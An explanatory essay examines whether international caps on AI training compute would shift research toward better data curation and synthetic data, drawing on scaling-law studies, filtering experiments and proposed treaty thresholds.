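# Would limits on AI computing power push research toward better data and synthetic data?

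## What would a compute cap limit, and what would it leave open?

A compute cap limits the computing power that a developer may use to train artificial intelligence. It can apply to the arithmetic in one training run or to the number of AI chips that a company or country holds. Researchers who think that very capable AI could escape human control have proposed caps to slow or stop its development. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China to hold back a rival. Because neither measure limits the quality of training data, some argue that once a cap stops developers from adding computing power, better data will become their main way to make progress, and researchers and money will move into selecting data and having models write it.

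### Compute, algorithms and data

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as the main drivers of AI progress, and argues that if governments control only compute, progress continues through the other two. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

Compute here means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Algorithms are the structure of the model, the procedure that adjusts it during training, and the software that keeps the chips busy. Data is what the model learns from. For a language model this is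 mostly text, which developers count in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In pretraining, the first and most general stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. Later stages, called post-training, shape its skills and behaviour. Part of post-training takes place in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, where a model learns by trial and error on automatically scored tasks, such as programming problems with tests. Developers buy and build these environments much as they do datasets, so it makes sense to count them as data.

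Work on data mostly means curation or synthesis. Data curation is selecting, filtering, deduplicating and mixing existing data. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. That model is called the teacher model and is usually stronger than the model being trained. Training another model on the teacher's outputs is called distillation. Developers test whether a new filter or batch of synthetic text helps by running ablations, which are trial training runs, often small, in which they change one ingredient and measure the effect.

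A rule of thumb connects the size of a model, the amount of data and the compute bill:

C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. When the model reads a token and makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs roughly twice as much again, which makes four more. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^24 FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Under a cap at that level, a developer who wanted to double the number of tokens would have to halve the model. (The rule is approximate, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N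 counts only the ones in use.)

The formula has a term for the quantity of data but none for its quality. Training on a trillion tokens of advertising copy takes as much compute as training on a trillion tokens of good textbooks. A cap on C therefore limits model size and data quantity jointly, but the developer can still choose which tokens to train on. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a summary of an interview, reports seven things that Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks matter for progress. It lists the amount of data as one item and its quality and distribution as another.

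Two further terms help compare a gain from data with a gain from chips. A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a cleaner dataset cuts that compute from 3 × 10^24 FLOP to 10^24 FLOP, its multiplier is three. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the multipliers from all improvements in algorithms and data. A developer who uses this dataset and trains with 10^24 FLOP therefore has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

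*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical rate at which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for three years under a fixed cap, a training run at the limit would match one that needed 27 times as much compute at the start. Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms and data would make models at their threshold more capable, potentially much more, before any treaty came into effect.

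### Kinds of cap

A treaty could count operations or it could count chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, separates the two as FLOP caps and hardware caps. Barnett's FLOP cap is a budget: an actor may use so many operations in a period, for example 10^21 FLOP a month, and the allowance then resets. Most treaty proposals count differently and set a ceiling on each training run. A hardware cap restricts the combined speed of the chips that an actor may own and use. Barnett's example is 5,000 trillion operations a second, which allows five H100s. (The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and writers on the subject use it as a unit of measurement.)

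A hardware cap limits how fast a developer can compute, but not for how long. For example, 16 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and running at half that rate, would perform 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. A developer could in principle complete a large training run on few chips, but the model would be long out of date by the time it was finished.

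These caps would affect data work differently. Under a ceiling on each training run, a developer could run any number of ablations below the ceiling, and the computation a teacher model uses to write text would not count because it isn't part of a training run. The developer could therefore use many chips to improve data without breaking the rules. Under a monthly budget or a limit on chips, data work and training would draw on the same allowance, so using a teacher model to write text would leave less computing power for training.

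Export controls are a third case, and the only one with a track record. They restrict which chips companies may sell to a country, which partially caps the computing power of that country's labs. They don't limit the size of any training run, the labs keep the chips they already own, and competitors elsewhere continue to scale up. The controls can leave labs compute-poor, meaning they have roughly a tenth or less of the computing power of the leading companies. Barnett doubts that such controls slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival states, since the hardware already there is probably enough for that research.

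### Where the proposals set the limit

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four give specific numbers. Under the strictest, by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

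*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes 10^25 as an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, while Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would require a licence for runs from 10^25 and ban only those above 10^27. The remaining proposal in the comparison has the same two thresholds as *A Narrow Path*, but its speed limits are ten times higher.

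| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on chips | Effect on models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s | Stops frontier models and some open ones |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | Stops most frontier models |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s), licence above 10^17 (about 100) | Run ceiling stops none, but the chip limit could |

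The last column rests on a few estimates. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Both would violate a ban set at 10^24 but not one set at 10^25. Barnett estimates that developers used 10 to 100 times more than 10^24 FLOP to train the frontier models of 2025, which puts those models between 10^25 and 10^26. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took about 10^21 FLOP and would need no permission under any of these schemes.

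A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have left the largest developers of 2025 at least a tenfold margin. A developer whose runs grew fourfold a year from 10^26 FLOP would reach it in about twenty months. In Miotti and colleagues' scheme, though, the chip limit would constrain developers sooner, because a cluster of the maximum permitted speed, running at half its rated capacity for 100 days, would perform only about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

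As of December 2026, no global cap is in force. The European Union's AI Act uses compute thresholds, as did a former US executive order, but crossing them triggers duties such as reporting and does not make a training run illegal. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies and governments slow AI progress, but added that this "does not mean halting model training". President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that refusal and Amodei's concession that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

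Later that month, the White House and the heads of the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes independent audits, a planned ten-person oversight board and presidential support for building data centres faster. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, gives the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, limits on the pace of frontier AI still depended on future legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave an early outline of a possible law and called a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

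### The argument in four premises

With no global cap to observe, the claim that one would push research toward data has to stand on its parts. It needs four things to be true:

1. The cap binds, meaning that it holds developers below the compute they would otherwise use.
2. Developers can still improve their data under the cap.
3. Better data offers more than the other options that remain.
4. People and money follow the returns.

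Whether a cap binds depends partly on how its threshold compares with the compute developers actually use, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP is a very different policy from one of 10^27. It also depends on enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million or so AI chips have no traceable owner. A strict cap could therefore limit the companies that declare their chips but miss a determined evader.

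The useful evidence that data can still improve comes from scaling theory, which relates a model's performance to its number of parameters and amount of training data, and from experiments that hold compute fixed and change only the data. Microsoft's Phi models, small language models that relied heavily on synthetic text, are the best-known attempt to get strong performance from little compute. But ablations and teacher models also require compute, so a cap on chips could be tight enough to deprive work on data of the compute it needs.

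The argument is weakest when it compares data with other options. Barnett remarks that strong caps would probably "change the type of innovations being developed", toward ones that take less compute to develop and that suit models which take less compute to train. This is a conjecture, listed among the limitations of a study of past innovations, made while the leading labs had plenty of compute. Barnett says the analysis does not model how researchers would adapt to scarcity. The remark also does not single out data. It would apply equally to a better optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) or a form of attention (the operation by which a language model relates tokens to one another) that needs less compute. Showing that research would shift toward data in particular would require measurements of how much of the past gain in efficiency came from data and how much from everything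 else. The direction of research would also depend on the treaty, since Scher and colleagues would restrict some research along with compute.

Evidence on how labs allocate people and money comes from budgets, hiring, data purchases, and what labs under export controls chose to work on. It should be read with three separate questions in mind: whether better data can replace compute, whether effort has moved toward data, and whether scarce compute caused the move. Heavy spending on synthetic data by a lab short of chips is weak evidence that scarcity caused it if a lab with plenty of chips does the same. Testing the cause requires comparing compute-poor and compute-rich developers over the same years, and even that comparison is hard to interpret because, as Scher notes, the extent to which compute holds back research at the frontier "is not publicly established".

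## Why would limited compute make better data more valuable?

For a cap to push research toward data, better data has to be worth something next to the chips that the cap rules out. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, let one calculate how much. They give a model's expected loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Most work on the subject builds on the law that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 models:

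L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for any model, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. One version of the fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Compute is 6ND, so on a fixed compute budget, training on more tokens requires a smaller model. Because α and β are close, the best compromise is to increase model size and training data together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used similar compute but had four times the parameters and a quarter of the training data.

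### Quality as a multiplier on compute

Suppose a developer improves the data until each token teaches as much as q ordinary tokens. Then D tokens do the work of qD, and the law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

If D′ = qD, multiplying both sides of C = 6ND by q gives qC = 6ND′. The developer therefore faces the same problem as someone with ordinary data and a compute budget of qC, and can reach the same loss, so q is a compute multiplier.

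To get the full benefit of a q of 4, the developer has to train a model about twice as large on half as many tokens, because the best ratio falls from 20 tokens per parameter to 5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication of the original fit, mentions a similar earlier finding that the best ratio is lower on higher-quality data.

A cap fixes C, but q can still grow. So can the gains from better algorithms, which enter the formula in much the same way, but few other factors can. But the formula doesn't imply that a cap makes q more valuable. With the constants above, a fourfold multiplier removes about 19% of the avoidable loss (L minus E) whether the budget is 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP. So far in the argument, the cap only removes the alternative of buying four times as many chips.

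Real data may not follow the formula. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) tested it in *Scaling Laws Revisited* by deliberately damaging text. They trained small language models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens, after replacing half the tokens with random ones in up to half of the documents. They found that the third term of the law was B/(D^β Q^γ), where Q is the share of undamaged documents and both exponents are near 0.40. Each token's worth is therefore roughly proportional to Q, so if half the documents are damaged, a token is worth about half as much as a clean one. This supports the shape of the formula, but it is only weak evidence of how much filtering improves real web text, where the faults are subtler than random words.

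The best evidence that better data can substitute for compute comes from Apple. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained on the top tenth. Across more than 500 models and budgets of roughly 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, matching the performance of their selection took 4.7 times as much compute with unfiltered data and 1.8 to 2.8 times as much with strong existing filters. At the threefold annual rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a 4.7-fold gain would take about 17 months.

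### The best filter depends on the budget

Filtering discards text, and how much a developer can discard depends on how many tokens the training run needs. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, this becomes C = 0.3D², so the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute.

The stronger reason to expect limited compute to make good data more valuable is that a developer who trains on fewer tokens can be more selective. Suppose a developer has a pool of 100 trillion raw tokens, ranked from best to worst. A run of 10^24 FLOP trains a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, so the developer can use the best 2% of the pool without repeating any of it. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens, so the developer must use the best 18% or repeat the best text several times.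 The smaller run therefore has better text on average, and its q relative to unfiltered data is higher.

The benefit of strict data filtering can disappear as compute grows. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. A popular filter kept the best 10% of a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million samples, it did worse than no filter at all, because the model had already seen each filtered pair more than 30 times and had little left to learn from it.

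The same reversal happens in language models, though at a much larger scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for as long as training helped. They compared the raw text of the smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the raw text.

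Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data would start to beat using RefinedWeb (a standard filter that keeps 13% of the data) at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs and a million times the strictest proposed ceiling. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck, and a binding cap would make that bottleneck permanent.

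Scarcity of good text may not be the whole explanation. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share of data to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23, even when no model read anything twice. They suggest that small models need a narrow selection of text, while large ones can learn from noisier and more varied text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend in a similar experiment after accounting for random variation between runs, and attributes the disagreement to extrapolation. The criticism has some force, since the scaling-law runs by Mizrahi and colleagues stopped at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, well short of 10^23. The calculation based on the limited pool of good text doesn't depend on this dispute.

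### How far repetition stretches good text

A developer at 10^26 FLOP could avoid the looser filter by training for four epochs (full passes through the dataset) on the best 4.6% of the pool, or for ten epochs on the best 1.8%. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure how much later epochs help. Four epochs worked almost as well as one epoch on four times as much data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens.

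They then fitted a formula in which repeated tokens gradually lose value:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. D′ can't exceed 16U, however many times the model trains on the same text. By this formula, ten passes over the best 1.8 trillion tokens are worth about 14 trillion fresh tokens. Loosening the filter to 18% would then beat repetition only if the average token in the larger set were at least 78% as useful as one in the smaller set.

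Later measurements give repeated data a lower value. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with runs on fresh data. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% of new text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. Too many passes can also leave a model worse off than a single pass, which the 2023 formula doesn't allow. The extra loss depended only on the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. For the 10^26 run, their fit gives an extra loss of about 0.01 bits per byte for four passes over the best 4.6%, and about 0.10 for ten passes over the best 1.8%.

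Chai and Xiong trained models of at most two billion parameters without weight decay, a common technique that makes repetition less harmful, so those figures are rough estimates for frontier models. The direction of their result agrees with *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which recommends filtering less strictly rather than repeating text many times when good text is scarce.

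A fixed stock of text therefore limits how much compute is worth spending. In Chai and Xiong's fits, the best run on a given stock stopped improving after five or six epochs. For the 1.8 trillion tokens in the example, that point would be roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would never reach it, but one under a cap of 10^27 would easily pass it and need more text.

### When less data is better

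Even with plenty of compute, training on a small subset of a dataset sometimes works better than training on all of it. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) works out when this happens in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A linear classifier learns to sort points into two classes from labelled examples. A "generator" supplies the labels and may get some wrong. An imperfect "oracle" chooses which examples to keep, either hard ones near the boundary between the classes or easy ones far from it. The test error depends on how well the generator and the oracle agree with the truth and each other, the share of examples kept, and the number of examples per dimension.

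Dohmatob and colleagues compared four cases, with few or many examples and an accurate or inaccurate generator. In three of them, keeping all the data gave the lowest error. Discarding most of it was better only when examples were abundant and the generator was accurate, and in that case it was best to keep the hard examples. They also proved that keeping the easy examples is better when the generator is poor, the oracle is excellent, and one has to keep a fixed share of plentiful data.

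An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed the same switch. Keeping the easy examples worked better when the model that wrote the labels had learned from only 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. Every dataset size used the same number of training steps, so the difference didn't come from extra compute. In a further test, a model trained repeatedly on its own labels got steadily worse if it used all of them, but maintained its performance if it kept only the hard, valid examples.

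Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain why language models sometimes learn more from a small, selected dataset and sometimes from a larger one. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 16.5% to 56.7% after training on 1,000 solutions chosen from a set of 59,000, but only to 53.3% after training on the whole set. On the hardest questions, more data was better, and scores rose from 28% with 1,000 examples to 65% with a million. They attribute the difference to the model already being strong on most problems but weak on the hardest. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and the datasets differed in origin as well as size.

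The thousand solutions worked because pretraining had already made the model strong, so this result is less encouraging for developers under a compute cap than it looks. A cap low enough to hold back pretraining would leave them with weaker models, and according to the theory, developers should keep more of their data when training weaker models.

### Reaching the ceiling sooner, or raising it

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two effects that may explain why curation gives a better model at one budget. Acceleration means reaching the same performance with less data. Advancement means improving the best performance the model could reach with unlimited training.

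Curation can improve a model's final performance only if the data the model would otherwise train on differ from the target, which is the text or tasks that developers will judge it by. If the uncurated data already match the target, a model trained on them to the end has minimised its loss on the target too. No other selection of data can beat that result, so curation can only help the model reach it sooner.

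Wang and colleagues looked for a mismatch between the training data and the target before curating any data. They trained one model on uncurated data and compared its loss on the target with its loss on the training data. Because some text is harder to predict, they subtracted the same difference for a reference model and called the result Δ. They then tested five methods of mixing data from seven sources on models with 160 million parameters, and repeated the comparison for one method, TANDEM, at 1.1 billion. They measured performance by perplexity, which is calculated from loss and is also better when lower.

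| Setting | Δ | Equal mixture, 160M parameters | TANDEM, 160M parameters | TANDEM's gain at 1.1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target matches the training data | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.66 | 0.11 |
| Small sources run out and repeat | 0.649 | 28.60 | 26.02 | 2.29 |
| Target comes from a source left out of training | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.24 | 5.31 |

In the matched setting, a method called RegMix led the equal mixture by 3.5 points partway through training, but the lead disappeared by the end. In the other two settings, the gains lasted through the largest budgets tested.

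A second experiment changed only the target for data selection. Selection methods kept 60% of a pool of five billion tokens of mathematical web text, and a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on what they kept. When the target was more text of the same kind, the model averaged 17.5% on eight tests with the best method, compared with 17.2% with the full pool. When the target was a collection of worked mathematics problems, the model averaged 31.3% with the same method.

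Without a cap, acceleration mostly gives a developer a temporary lead, because a competitor with ordinary data and more chips can train for longer and catch up. Under a permanent cap on training runs, competitors can't train past the limit, so the lead can last. If RegMix's budget had run out partway through, the developer would have kept the 3.5 points. Acceleration still can't take a model past the level that unlimited training on ordinary data would reach, but under a strict cap, models would be far below that level.

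Advancement would matter too, because it improves what a model can eventually do at a given task. But it is useful at any compute budget, so a cap adds less to the case for it. A cap strengthens the case most for data work that more compute would otherwise make unnecessary. This inference goes beyond the evidence from Wang and colleagues, who tested only small models on a few billion tokens.

### Longer training, narrower data and the stock of text

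The filtering example assumed 20 tokens per parameter, and many developers use far more. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The penalty for moderate overtraining is small: a formula in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) implies about 3% more loss at ten times the optimal ratio. Mohri and colleagues take 600 as a modern figure, following the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. The effect on the imaginary pool of 100 trillion tokens is large:

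| Training run | Share needed at 20 tokens per parameter | At 600 | At 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 18% | 100% | 178% |

A run of 10^24 FLOP at Llama's ratio needs as much text as a run of 10^26 FLOP at the ratio in the example, so most of the room for selective filtering disappears. Repeating data recovers some of that room, since models trained for longer tolerate more epochs. But Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *InfoLaw* that giving good data more weight increases repetition and can make an overtrained model worse.

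The type of cap would affect which column applies. A cap on training runs would let developers run their models on as many chips as they like, so they might accept a larger model that takes more computing power to serve and move back toward 20. A cap on chips would also limit the computing power available to serve users, so developers would have more reason to train small models for a long time and less room to be selective about data.

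Strict data selection also narrows what a model learns. The version of Mizrahi and colleagues' filter that targeted ten standard benchmarks gave the best results on those ten. On 39 others it scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for an ordinary quality filter. Even among the ten, the multiplier over unfiltered data ranged from 1.8 on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns to 10.4 on school science questions. A single value of q therefore leaves out a lot of variation, and a developer who tunes data to a few benchmarks will probably overestimate it. Text that looks worthless can also help. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the larger models improved when they trained on extra documents with the words in random order.

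The last limit is the supply of good text, which developers wouldn't soon exhaust under a strict compute cap. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for the whole internet. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public dataset, has about 3.8 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is twice what a 10^24 FLOP training run needs, but less than a fifth of the 20 trillion that a model with a trillion parameters would need.

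But filtering may raise q several times over and then level off. A developer who already trains on the best 2% of the web can gain a little more by ranking documents more accurately, but no filter can produce text better than the best in the pool. To keep raising q, developers would need new text that is better than what they can find, and producing that text with models takes compute.

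## Is data the main source of progress that a cap leaves open?

Under a cap, researchers would have to divide their time between data and every other improvement that needs no extra chips. How much each kind of improvement has contributed so far is a fair first guide to where their effort would go. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, whose interview with Amodei came up earlier, and J. Han published an experiment that measured these contributions directly for pretraining.

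They chose one openly documented training recipe and one public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus. A recipe is everything except the data, such as the architecture, the optimiser and the initial parameter values. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's and the latest was OLMo 2's. The earliest corpus was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The latest was Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick useful pages from a crawl of the whole web.

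Models that learn from different text can't be compared fairly by their loss on any one corpus, so Patel and Han scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At each of five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance of parameters and tokens. Then they calculated how much less compute a newer corpus or recipe needed to match an older one's score. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51 a year, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 a year.

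The gains from better recipes and better data looked nearly independent. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once each, at a budget of about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and fitted a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and another for the corpus to an average score. The formula explained 88% of the variation, which suggests that a lab can benefit from better data without adopting the matching recipe. But the remaining 12% is small mainly compared with the effect of data, and may not be small compared with the weaker effect of recipes. The compute gains also overlap. Moving both recipe and corpus from 2019 to 2025 gave a multiplier of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, while independent gains would have given 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44.

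### How far the result reaches

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. The strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, is 100,000 times higher. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity to absorb poor text. They also think the experiment undervalues recipes, because much of the work on recipes went into making large training runs possible. Stabler normalisation, for example, does little for a small model but can keep a very large one from failing partway through training.

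In one respect, data matters more at larger scale. The small runs never exhausted OpenWebText, but a run of 10^24 FLOP at the same ratio of tokens to parameters would have to repeat it about 200 times, well past the point where repetition helps. Newer corpora would easily outperform OpenWebText at that scale, but because of their size rather than their quality.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a 2020 corpus that includes code, patents, legal opinions and biomedical papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the benchmarks, which consist of questions in ordinary English, and expect programming tests to give very different numbers.

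The experiment also didn't include synthetic data, text written by paid experts or reinforcement learning. Most of the corpora are selections from the same public web archive. The multiplier of 12.0 therefore mainly measures curation, which can't keep delivering gains like this from a fixed stock of text.

### The case that "algorithmic" progress is mostly data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, proposed almost exactly this test in 2025 and predicted that the datasets would matter more. Forecasters usually attribute part of AI progress to growth in compute and call the rest algorithmic progress. Millidge argued that most of this "algorithmic progress" comes from better data. He saw few algorithmic changes that had a large effect over the preceding few years, while labs had moved from almost uncurated web pages to synthetic and expert-written text aimed at the tasks on which people judge models.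 His main example was Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better.

Millidge offered this as a judgement from experience, without detailed measurements. The Qwen3 example is weak evidence because its developers also used a larger dataset, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Patel and Han's result supports the direction of his claim, but they tested curation, and his argument depends at least as much on synthetic and expert-written text, which they left out.

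*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, accepts that data matters but gives it a smaller share. Its example is nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. The essay divides this into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips, and 8 from better data. These are guesses, and the writer says they have no experience training language models. By these guesses, data is the largest single factor, but better algorithms and tuned software together contribute a factor of 12.5.

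Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, thought the strongest part of Millidge's case was synthetic data and distillation. Its 2026 review of software progress (its term for gains from algorithms and data together) gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But some of the apparent progress in efficiency comes from the compute used to train the teacher, which the usual accounting leaves out. The review also notes that progress still looks very fast in some estimates that deliberately leave out distilled models.

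### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trace most of the measured gains to two changes, neither of them in the data. They tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. First they took a Transformer (the architecture behind almost all current language models) with only 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern features one at a time. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A newer optimiser reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17.

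The gains also overlapped, as they did in Patel and Han's experiment. In measurements, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM (the older design it replaced, which reads text one token at a time), whereas multiplying the separate estimates gave 21.7.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at many sizes. The avoidable loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and only C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. If these trends hold up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers at that scale is equivalent to having 352 times as much compute.

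The second change came from Hoffmann and colleagues, who showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. The loss from this mistake also grows with the budget, and fixing it contributes a factor of 3.7. Everything else in the reconstruction contributes a factor of about 2.6, which brings the total to 3,360. The first two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide up a product.

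The total is uncertain because the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured result at 10^16 FLOP. The two changes would still account for most of the total.

This result and Patel and Han's can both be right, because the two studies hardly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text and left data out of their total, so the 88% is a share of the gains from everything except data. They suggest that data selection could explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between their total and 22,000, along with better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations, or errors in their extrapolation. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer,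 and gave every recipe its best model size, so their design excluded the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most important.

### What a cap does to these gains

If an improvement's multiplier grows with compute, a cap on compute also caps the multiplier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM at about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 28 at 10^17, an almost fivefold rise for a hundredfold increase in compute. If that rate held at larger scales, an innovation of this kind would be worth about a fifth as much to a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP as to one using 10^26.

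Much of the apparently steady progress from new algorithms may therefore have come from a few old ones becoming more valuable as compute grew. Using Gundlach and colleagues' projections for 2017 to 2025, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the actual growth in compute. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that slower progress would have come from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

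The advantage of filtering data tends to fade as compute grows, while architectural gains tend to increase. A cap would therefore preserve the value of good filtering and stop architectural gains from growing, which is a reason to expect relative returns to shift toward data. This shift isn't certain, because better data might also make the scaling curve steeper, in which case a cap would limit some of its benefit too.

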